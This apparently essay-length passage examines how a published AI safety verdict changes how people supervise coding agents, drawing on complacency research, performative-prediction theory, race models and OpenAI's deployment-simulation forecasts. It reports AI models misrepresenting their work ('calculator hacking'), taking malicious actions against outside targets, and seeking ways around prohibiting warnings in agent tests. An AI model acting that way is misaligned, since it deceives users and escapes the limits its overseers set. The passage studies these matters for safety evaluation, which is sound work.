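OpenAI has published much more about exposure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That share had reached 25.6% of sampled individual users by May, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

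Some of this growth would have happened without a favourable safety result, so most of it may be ordinary drift. It still reduces the margin if the company is concerned with the total number of harmful actions that get through. Fivefold growth in users would take up most of a 7.8-fold margin even if each person used the agent exactly as before.

OpenAI's staff are an early example of how thinly one person's supervision can be spread across AI agents. In one week in June, 28.6% of those using Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point. The heaviest 1% of these users each ran at least 71 hours of agent work a day across their parallel agents, more than one person could read. Most outside users ran far less, and about two thirds never ran two agents at once.

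### Why people stop watching reliable machines

Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before coding agents existed. They call it automation complacency, which means that people monitor an automatic system too little and miss its failures. For the classic study *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to notice when the system missed a fault.

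Volunteers whose automatic system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between good and bad periods. Volunteers monitored the gauges well when they had no other task. So an engineer who runs four dependable agents while writing something else is in about the worst position to notice a rare mistake.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. So telling reviewers to concentrate probably won't restore the catch rate, but giving them fewer tasks at once might.

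Drivers show the same decline over weeks in cars that steer and keep their distance automatically but still require the driver to watch the road. Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, recorded volunteers in such cars. After a month with a system that did both, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. The group was small, and the researchers measured attention, not crashes.

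Naomi Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared drivers with different amounts of experience using driver-assistance systems for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. People who owned cars with these systems were nearly twice as likely to drive distracted when the systems were on as when they were off. People who had borrowed such cars for a few weeks were less distracted with the systems on. A short trial with new users would have suggested that the systems reduce distraction, and a two-week trial of an AI agent could easily be misleading in the same way.

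The closest long-term evidence for software comes from people who review code that AI agents submit to public projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' records.

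The agents may have written better code, a possibility acknowledged in the study. Better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments, so neither trend proves that people were reading less. But improvement is a less complete explanation because the rise in approvals was more closely related to each reviewer's own experience than to the date, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Someone would have to count the faults that reviewers missed to settle the question.

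*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval. These figures can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without problems.

### When people are told that an AI is accurate or certified

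Most of this evidence concerns trust that people build by using a system. Announcing that a system is safe could change behaviour before anyone has used it. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested a similar announcement, about a model's accuracy, in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Those who had read that the model was more accurate followed it more often, but the effect shrank once they had seen how well it performed.

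If the same holds for AI agents, a favourable verdict will most change the behaviour of new users, who have the least practice at spotting an agent's mistakes. Experienced users will rely more on what they have seen, which may be a long run without obvious trouble. That is weak evidence of safety if the failures are rare or easy to miss.

Certificates have a less consistent effect. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) found that a label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. *In Seal We Trust?* (Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A seal from an evaluator with a strong reputation should therefore increase trust more than one from an unknown evaluator.

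Both certification studies asked people how they felt about a system, but neither put them in charge of an agent for a month and counted the mistakes they let through. We therefore can't tell from the results what share of an agent's mistakes people catch. A company could measure this by repeating Anthropic's experiment with two groups of testers and having only one group read the favourable evaluation first.

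## Finding a verdict that stays true when people act on it

An evaluator can use the logs and experiments on coding agents to build a response function, a rule or estimate of how deployment conditions change with the announced level of risk. The evaluator can then look for a self-consistent verdict, one that is still true after everyone has responded to it. Social scientists asked in the 1950s whether such a statement can exist.

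### The 1954 theorem

Oskar Morgenstern had argued that an influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They asked when a public prediction will come true anyway. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader (the bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect).

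They reached the same answer, which Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner explain with a drawing in their survey *Performative Prediction*. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Plotting the outcome that each forecast leads to gives a line from the left edge to the right. The outcome equals the forecast on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. If the line has no breaks and stays inside the square, it must touch that diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

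The proof requires the outcome to stay within fixed bounds and to respond continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Users and actions come in whole numbers, so strictly the line has small steps, but these hardly matter with millions of actions. The theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it.

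### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator announces r, the number of serious failures to expect from an agent each month, and people respond by using the agent for u million actions a month:

u = 10 − 4r

actual risk = 0.4u

If the evaluator announces no risk, people use the agent for 10 million actions and four serious failures follow. Each announced failure cuts use by 4 million actions, so nobody uses the agent once the announced risk reaches 2.5 failures. Combining the two equations gives an actual risk of 4 − 1.6r, where r is the announced risk. The actual and announced risks are equal when r is about 1.54, with use at about 3.85 million actions.

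An evaluator who doesn't know the response function might measure the risk after each announcement and publish the new figure. The table compares this evaluator with a more cautious one, who publishes a figure halfway between the old one and the new measurement.

| Round | Announced (full correction) | Actual | Announced (half correction) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
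| 2 | 2.40 | 0.16 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 3.74 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 3.74 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.53 | 1.55 |

With full correction, the figures swing wider and wider until they alternate between 0 and 4. Every figure after the first accurately measures the previous period but is a bad forecast of the next one. Even an evaluator who begins at 1.5, close to the right answer, announces zero risk by the ninth round, because each error is 1.6 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction.

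That 1.6 is the strength of the response (4) multiplied by the danger of each million actions (0.4). If people responded half as strongly, the factor would be 0.8 and full correction would settle, though slowly. Moving halfway reduces the factor from 1.6 to 0.3, so the errors shrink quickly.

If the response is a straight line, two rounds are enough to find the verdict that stays true after it is announced. Announcing 1 led to 2.4 and announcing 2.4 led to 0.16. On the line through those two points, the announced and resulting values are equal at 1.54. But it would be much better to estimate the response from a trial with a few teams than to expose every customer to these swings.

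### How much the evaluator has to know

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 result requires the forecaster to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. If each announced failure cuts use by 3 million actions instead of the assumed 4 million, announcing 1.54 failures leads to 2.15, 40% more than announced.

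A verdict that stays true when people act on it may not exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of an economy under uncertainty. He found that even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A subtler problem arises when the evaluator is unsure how people will react. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), a forecaster who wants to minimise squared error should publish an unbiased forecast if the reaction is known exactly. If the reaction is uncertain, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is generally biased. Suppose the 1.6 in the example is equally likely to be 0.8 or 2.4. The evaluator then minimises expected squared error by announcing 1.41 failures, despite expecting 1.75 to follow. A lower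 figure provokes a smaller reaction, which makes the outcome easier to predict. An employer who graded evaluators purely on accuracy would therefore give them a reason to understate the danger.

An upper limit is easier to keep true than a single figure. Suppose the evaluator announces "at most 2.3 serious failures a month" and people respond as if the figure were 2.3. There are then about 2.2 failures a month under the weaker response, while under the stronger one people stop using the agent altogether. The statement is true either way, but in the second case people give up a tool they could have used fairly safely.

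This works because people use a system less when its announced risk is higher. Where a warning makes matters worse, as in Merton's bank run, announcing a higher ceiling could raise the actual risk.

### When the only verdicts are "safe" and "not safe"

Many verdicts are a single word, which breaks the continuity condition. Suppose "safe" means at most two failures a month, and a company runs 10 million actions a month if the verdict is "safe" and 2 million if it is "not safe". A verdict of "safe" would be false because four failures a month would follow, and "not safe" would be false because only 0.8 would. Neither verdict can be true because use jumps from 2 million to 10 million actions without passing through the levels in between.

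Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues give a simple version of this problem in a 2020 paper also called *Performative Prediction*. In their example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A forecaster who keeps updating to match the latest outcome alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A company that re-evaluated its agent every quarter could do the same, approving it after each quiet period and withdrawing approval after each busy one.

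The evaluator can give a verdict that stays true by including a usage limit. "Safe up to 5 million actions a month" is true, because 5 million actions bring exactly two failures. It stays true even if the company ignores the limit and runs 10 million, but four failures then follow, so somebody has to enforce the limit for it to reduce harm.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who chooses partly at random among several forecasting rules can always match outcomes on average, however people respond, even if their response is not continuous. In the simplified example, the forecaster could announce just under one half on some days and exactly one half on others. The outcomes would average one half, as forecast, but the forecasts would give no useful warning of which days would turn out badly. A company deciding on one release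 needs that warning, so it gets little from an evaluator whose verdicts are right on average.

### Stable and optimal predictions

The 2020 paper "Performative Prediction" founded the field of that name. Its main tool is the distribution map, a function that gives the data a company would see after deploying each possible model. For example, a bank with a harsh credit-scoring model would charge some customers higher interest, and more of them would default as a result.

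A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining it on those data would return the same model. A model is "performatively optimal" if its errors after deployment are smaller than any other model's would be if that model were deployed instead.

One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, shows why these can differ. Put in simple numbers, the coin lands heads more often when the forecast is higher:

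chance of heads = 60% + ¼ × (forecast − 50%)

The stable forecast is 63.3%, because announcing it makes the chance of heads 63.3%. But a forecast of 70% has the smallest average squared error, even though announcing it makes the chance of heads 65%, five points lower than forecast. Its error is 0.2300, compared with 0.2322 for the stable forecast, because the higher forecast moves the chance of heads further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict.

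An "optimal" forecast in this field is therefore not necessarily a true one. The forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* applies the same reasoning to AI forecasters, which could earn points both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. A safety evaluator should want the stable forecast and judge separately whether its consequences are acceptable.

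Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining is sure to reach a stable model. The condition is:

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β limits how much a shift in the data can change the direction of the next correction. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. In the agent example, ε is 1.6, so full correction failed even though a self-consistent figure existed.

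### Why a stable verdict can be a bad outcome

Retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. Retraining converges in this example whenever ε is below γ/β, but once ε is above half that limit, the model it converges to has the largest possible error. The paper compares a stable model to an echo chamber because the data the model produces never contradict it.

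An accurate medical prediction can do serious harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes models that estimate how likely a hospital patient is to die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The prediction then counts as correct, even if treatment would have saved the patient.

There may also be several self-consistent verdicts, with very different results. For Merton's bank, both "solvent" and "insolvent" could come true once announced. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" (such as depositors in a bank run) and people who do the opposite "hermits" (such as drivers avoiding a busy road). With trackers, a forecast can come true mainly because people believe it.

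This could happen when companies share oversight of AI agents. If each company reviews an agent's code carefully only when it expects the others to, then "reviewers will catch most faults" and "reviewers will miss most faults" could each stay true when companies act on it. An evaluator who stopped looking after finding one of these predictions might endorse a far more dangerous situation than necessary.

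Data from one deployment can't show whether a different verdict would have been better. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether a model is stable takes only the data the model itself produces, whereas checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every alternative would have produced. Similarly, an evaluator can measure whether "at most two failures a month" was true, but not whether a stricter limit would have preserved most of the benefits with half the failures. They add that someone who knows the distribution map, which describes the data each model would produce, well enough to simulate it can try many rounds without affecting the real world. A company could simulate several verdicts this way before publishing one, as long as it can estimate reasonably well how people would respond.

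The company can also change how people respond to its verdict instead of just forecasting the response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which improves predictions under present conditions, from steering, which changes the conditions so that predictions do better. Capping an agent's use is a form of steering that makes a safety verdict true by preventing failures. A company could also make its verdict look true by discouraging people from reporting incidents. The published failure count would be the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to know how the company kept it low.

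### When a safer system leads a developer to take more risk

Real improvements also change the self-consistent figure. If better monitoring halves the danger of each action in the earlier example, from 0.4 to 0.2 failures per million actions, use rises from 3.85 million actions to 5.56 million, and the risk falls from 1.54 expected failures to 1.11. The extra use offsets 44% of the reduction that better monitoring would have achieved if use had stayed the same. The measured offsets for seat belts and helmets were also mostly partial or undetectable.

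The economist Philip Trammell has built a model in which the offset exceeds 100%. It concerns a developer deciding how capable a system to build and how widely to deploy it, when the system could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final). C stands for capability and deployment together, and S for the safety work that other people have done:

chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

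developer's payoff if everyone survives = C + k

The payoff in a catastrophe is zero, so k is how much better life without the system is than the catastrophe. Increasing capability, C, raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops adding capability where the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − k, or adds no risky capability at all if S is less than k.

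The table sets k to 1. Its last two columns add a ceiling of 3 on C.

| Safety work (S) | Chosen C | Survival | Chosen C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |

Doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 would have raised the chance of survival from 61% to 78% if the developer had left C at 1. Instead the developer triples C, and the chance falls to 47%. The choice makes sense by the developer's own standards, since its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

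Trammell compares safety work to a price cut, which leads customers to buy more. Doubling S lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same level of risk, so the developer chooses more capability. If k is zero, the developer adds just enough to cancel the safety gain, and the chance of survival stays at 37% regardless of the amount of safety work. If k is above zero, more safety work lowers the chance of survival as long as nothing else limits C.

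The ceiling changes this result. It could stand for running costs, a point where extra capability is no longer worth much, or a law. Once the developer reaches it, further safety work can only help. But the chance of survival at S = 6 is 61%, the same as at S = 2, so a great deal of safety work has produced no net gain. Trammell sees a similar pattern in aviation. The first prototypes were too dangerous for anyone to fly in regularly, so early improvements probably increased the total number of crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and passengers would have gained little from flying more recklessly.

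These percentages come from the chosen formulas, so they are poor evidence about the size of any real effect. Trammell expects the offset to be incomplete in most cases, partly because developers take time to respond and the risk is lower in the meantime.

### Do safety fears restrain developers now?

The model matters only if developers are holding back. One critic objected that they mostly aren't, and may never be. If companies are already building and deploying as fast as they can, they can't speed up much in response to safety work, so the work reduces risk. The critic added that much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which should make it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer presses ahead alone.

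Trammell largely accepted this about the AI systems of the time, but he expected it to change. Once a system offers enormous benefits and poses serious danger, its developer has far more to gain from going further but also more reason to hesitate, so safety work could lead the developer to release a lot of capability it had been holding back.

Events in 2026 give his reply some support. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April because it feared harm, and extra guardrails helped it release a model of the same class to everyone in June. This is only one case, and the guardrails may well have reduced the danger more than the wider release increased it.

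Trammell also distinguishes making a system safer from revealing how dangerous it is. In his model, an evaluation changes only the developer's estimate of S. If S is 2 but the developer believes it is 4 and chooses a C of 3, the chance of survival is 22%. An accurate evaluation leads the developer to reduce C to 1, which raises the chance to 61%.

An accurate evaluation can also lower the chance of survival. If the developer had believed that S was only 1.5, it would have chosen a C of 0.5, with a 78% chance of survival, and the same evaluation would have reduced this to 61%. Evaluations should therefore improve safety most when developers are overconfident.

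### Competition between developers

A developer with rivals has another reason to trade safety for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race model published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A lower level improves its chance of winning, and the winner's level is the chance of avoiding disaster. When one competitor cuts its safety to get ahead, the others have a reason to do the same.

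Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to safety breakthroughs. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes their model, in which companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but each company can use the gain to build a riskier, more capable system and beat its rivals, and this competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

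As in Trammell's model, safety improvements always help once companies have reached the highest performance they can practically achieve. Oddly, this means a small improvement is most useful where companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at that limit, while fairly careful companies have more room to respond by raising performance.

In Trammell's model, safety work can easily make everyone less safe. Modeling Cooperation considers such a complete reversal "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in the competitive model it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance, as well as a particular rule for deciding who wins. Trammell's formula makes the first assumption, since S protects against the most capable system as well as the least. A filter that stops today's agents from deleting files probably won't restrain a much more capable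 successor, so a developer couldn't rely on it to make building one safe. If the developer understands this, the offset should be smaller. If it wrongly believes that the filter will still work, the danger is greater than in either model.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition itself affects safety choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. People playing a game have much less at stake than a company's managers, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

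Publishing information about capabilities can ease or intensify competition between rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to use a dangerous military technology. The states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and take more risks to win when they learn that they are close. A summary of the work, *Information in risky technology races*, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems helpful at least in the early, uncertain stages, but cautions against relying heavily on any one model, including this one.

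*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can either publish the proof or stay silent. A warning lets defenders fix the problem, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, so the rival may accelerate even though it fully believes the warning. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

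Paying laboratories to report dangers can make a rival accelerate more often. Over part of the range in Ding's model, doubling a laboratory's total reward for reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so acceleration becomes four times as common. The rival's estimate of how advanced the reporting laboratories are doesn't change, so someone who studied only the published warnings would miss the effect.

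In this model, warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory gains only by lowering its own chance of suffering one, because it would stay silent if it expected the rival's response to do more harm than the warning prevented. Outside payments remove that safeguard, since a laboratory might then publish a harmful warning for the money. Ding finds that a limited payment can still help when the laboratory has little to lose from an accident.

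Public records show that OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding notes that the records can't show whether Anthropic's April warning about Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans. An evaluator's response function should therefore include rivals as well as customers. The verdict "at most two serious failures a month" could remain true of one company's agent while a competitor saw how widely customers had adopted it and removed human review from its own agent to catch up.

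## Testing under the conditions the verdict will create

An evaluator who has estimated how people will respond to a favourable verdict can test the system under the use they expect afterwards. Ordinary safety tests rarely do this, because they mostly consist of questions that testers wrote to be difficult or requests that earlier models handled badly. They show how a model can fail but not how often it will. OpenAI has published the best-documented attempt to predict how often, in which a model it hasn't released yet writes new replies in real past conversations.

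### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method in June. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe its five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
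2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind appears, using an AI grader with fixed instructions. These counts are the forecast.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Because the conversations are real, models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of samples from each group of traditional tests.

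The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or inventing the output of a tool.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI could compare the simulation with its older tests in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremist content, where they had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

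The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

However, assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model takes much less work than the simulation and did about as well when Williams and colleagues compared the two for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of a gain). It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Evaluators most want to predict these large changes, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

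The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much closer estimate.

To find out where such errors came from, OpenAI also replayed conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 after its release. This gives three figures for each kind of misbehaviour:

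| Figure | Conversations | Who wrote the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | From GPT-5.2's time | GPT-5.4 in the simulation |
| Replay | From GPT-5.4's time | GPT-5.4 in the simulation |
| Real rate | From GPT-5.4's time | GPT-5.4 in ordinary use |

The forecast differs from the replay only in the mix of conversations, and the replay differs from the real rate only in the environment, such as how the software runs the model and what its tools return. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If OpenAI had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a problem it has since fixed.

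### What old conversations leave out

A 2.5-fold error from the changing mix of conversations is encouraging, and so is the result of a test with public data. OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024, and found an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Conversations with much older models were therefore still useful, which matters to outside evaluators who can't see a company's logs. They should still expect some large misses, since OpenAI reports in a companion post that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within about 11-fold of the real rate.

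But none of this tests what happens when a verdict changes how people use a system. Each new GPT-5 model replaced one that people already used in the same product, with similar permissions, so its release gave them little reason to supervise it differently. The ChatGPT forecasts also left out business customers and Codex, where a change in supervision would matter most.

The method also can't capture changes in how people use the model, because it only regenerates one reply to a message that somebody wrote to the old model. It can't show that person delegating a bigger task next time or no longer reading the answers. Williams and colleagues write that their results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model is able or allowed to do, such as turning off human approval.

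OpenAI has applied the method to coding agents too, but only by replaying tasks that people had already given to earlier models. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own staff to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, with a second AI model imitating the responses of software tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model OpenAI released in September, describes a similar replay of 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better on the tasks people were giving to earlier models. But if staff responded by giving Astra three times as much work of the same kind, it would receive about 102 severe flags, more than Sol did.

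### Choosing what to vary

To cover a change in use, the evaluator has to create the new conditions. Trust is likely to change the agent's permissions, the length of its sessions, how closely people review its work and how clearly they write instructions, so these are the conditions to vary.

Changing only the instructions can greatly change how an AI system behaves. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A test that used only the more explicit instructions would have understated the rate of malicious actions about thirtyfold for hurried users who don't mention the internet.

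It isn't always obvious which part of a condition matters. Later in September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, and retested the model for that use. In one test, the model sometimes looked for a way around a warning that prohibited an action. It did this in 17.2% of runs with a time budget of four minutes and 15.0% with a one-year budget, so more time did not seem to make it more dangerous.

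The number of tasks did matter. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one, and often changed what the agent was allowed to do along the way without telling it directly. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6% of the 7-task runs and 19.7% of the 12-task runs. If every task carried the same independent risk, the longer runs would have had a rate of only about 14%, so the risk per task may also have grown. An evaluator who varied only the time budget would have missed this increase.

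The range of test conditions should extend past the forecast, in case the forecast is too low. An evaluator who expects sessions to grow from one hour to four could test at one, four and eight hours.

When there are many conditions to test, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical design. The researchers varied 12 features of their test scenarios, choosing the value of each one independently and at random for every run, across 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 scenarios. Whether a model was told to act independently or to consult people had one of the largest effects on how often it did things its users would disapprove of. Implying that a person would review its actions had a smaller and less consistent effect. Weaker review may therefore matter mainly because people catch less, not because the model behaves worse. However, the researchers had adjusted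 their scenarios until misbehaviour appeared, and they warn that the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

No one reviewed anything in those scenarios, so an evaluator also needs trials with real reviewers. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) suggests three useful levels of autonomy for these trials. Each participant had an agent that asked before sending every message, asked only when it detected sensitive information, or never asked.

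### An interaction between review and session length

Suppose a company tests a coding agent with two levels of review and two session lengths. The table gives invented figures for uncaught harmful actions per 1,000 hours of agent work.

| | One-hour sessions | Eight-hour sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 2 | 3 |
| Light review | 4 | 18 |

People now mostly use careful review and short sessions. An evaluator who changes one condition at a time finds that light review raises the figure from 2 to 4 and that long sessions raise it from 2 to 3. For both changes together, the evaluator would forecast 5 by adding the increases or 6 by multiplying the proportional increases, but the real figure is 18.

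Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on another. A careful reviewer catches an early mistake before the agent builds on it, and a short session leaves the agent little time to do so. In a long session with light review, the agent can repeat the mistake for hours. A favourable verdict encourages people to review less and delegate longer tasks, which makes this combination, the one the evaluator left out, more common.

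The evaluator can then combine the table with a forecast of how people will use the agent.

| Conditions | Harm per 1,000 hours | Share of hours before the verdict | Share of hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review, one hour | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Light review, one hour | 4 | 10% | 25% |
| Careful review, eight hours | 3 | 8% | 15% |
| Light review, eight hours | 18 | 2% | 40% |
| Average harm | | 2.6 | 9.1 |

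Even a perfect replay of present use would give 2.6. Using 6 instead of 18 for the untested combination would give a forecast for after the verdict of about 4.3, less than half the correct value.

The 2% of hours that already combine light review with long sessions are a useful source of realistic tasks. But the people who work this way now may be unusually skilled or careless, so the evaluator should also assign ordinary users to those conditions at random.

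Testing all four combinations needn't take more sessions than changing one condition at a time. With 1,200 sessions, an evaluator who changes one condition at a time needs three groups of 400, and each comparison uses 800 sessions. With four groups of 300, the evaluator can use all 1,200 to estimate the average effect of each condition. Measuring the interaction as precisely as those average effects takes about four times as many sessions. Where harmful actions are too rare to count, the evaluator can at least plant errors and measure how the reviewers' catch rate changes.

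Testing the dangerous combination matters more than the choice of statistical model. Järviniemi and colleagues' main analysis has no interaction terms, so it assumes that each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by the same amount whatever the other features are. Such a model, fitted to equal numbers of hours in all four cells of the example, would estimate about 17 for light review and long sessions, close to the true 18, but about 1 instead of 2 for present use.

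### Announcing the result at random

The table shows what happens at each level of review, but not which level people will choose once they hear that the agent has passed. The existing experiments on certificates don't show this either, so a company has to run its own trial.

Suppose 40 teams use the same agent with the same tools. The company tells 20 of them, picked at random, that the agent has passed its safety evaluation, and tells the other 20 when the trial ends. The announcement has to be true, so the company randomizes only its timing. It should assign whole teams instead of individuals because colleagues talk to each other.

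It then plants harmless errors in the agent's work and records how many each group catches. If uninformed teams catch 60% and informed teams catch 45%, the share of errors that gets through rises from 40% to 55%. If the informed teams also give the agent 30% more work, the number of uncaught errors rises by 79%. As with driver-assistance systems, a trial of a week or two could miss much of this.

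Some companies also loosen an agent's permissions automatically when it passes. To separate that rule from the effect of trust, the company can use four groups:

| | Permissions unchanged | Permissions loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the result | Present use | Effect of the rule |
| Told that the agent passed | Effect of belief | Both together |

If the system becomes less safe mainly because the rule broadens its permissions, the company can keep the old permissions and still publish the result. Keeping them won't help much if the main cause is people's belief that the system is safe. The test separates these causes imperfectly, because a team that suddenly gets broader permissions may guess why.

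### Freezing the forecast before release

An evaluator who can adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome can easily make it look accurate. OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before the researchers looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against, although both corrections made the simulation look worse.

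The table gives the p-value for the simulation's advantage at each stage.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against the older tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

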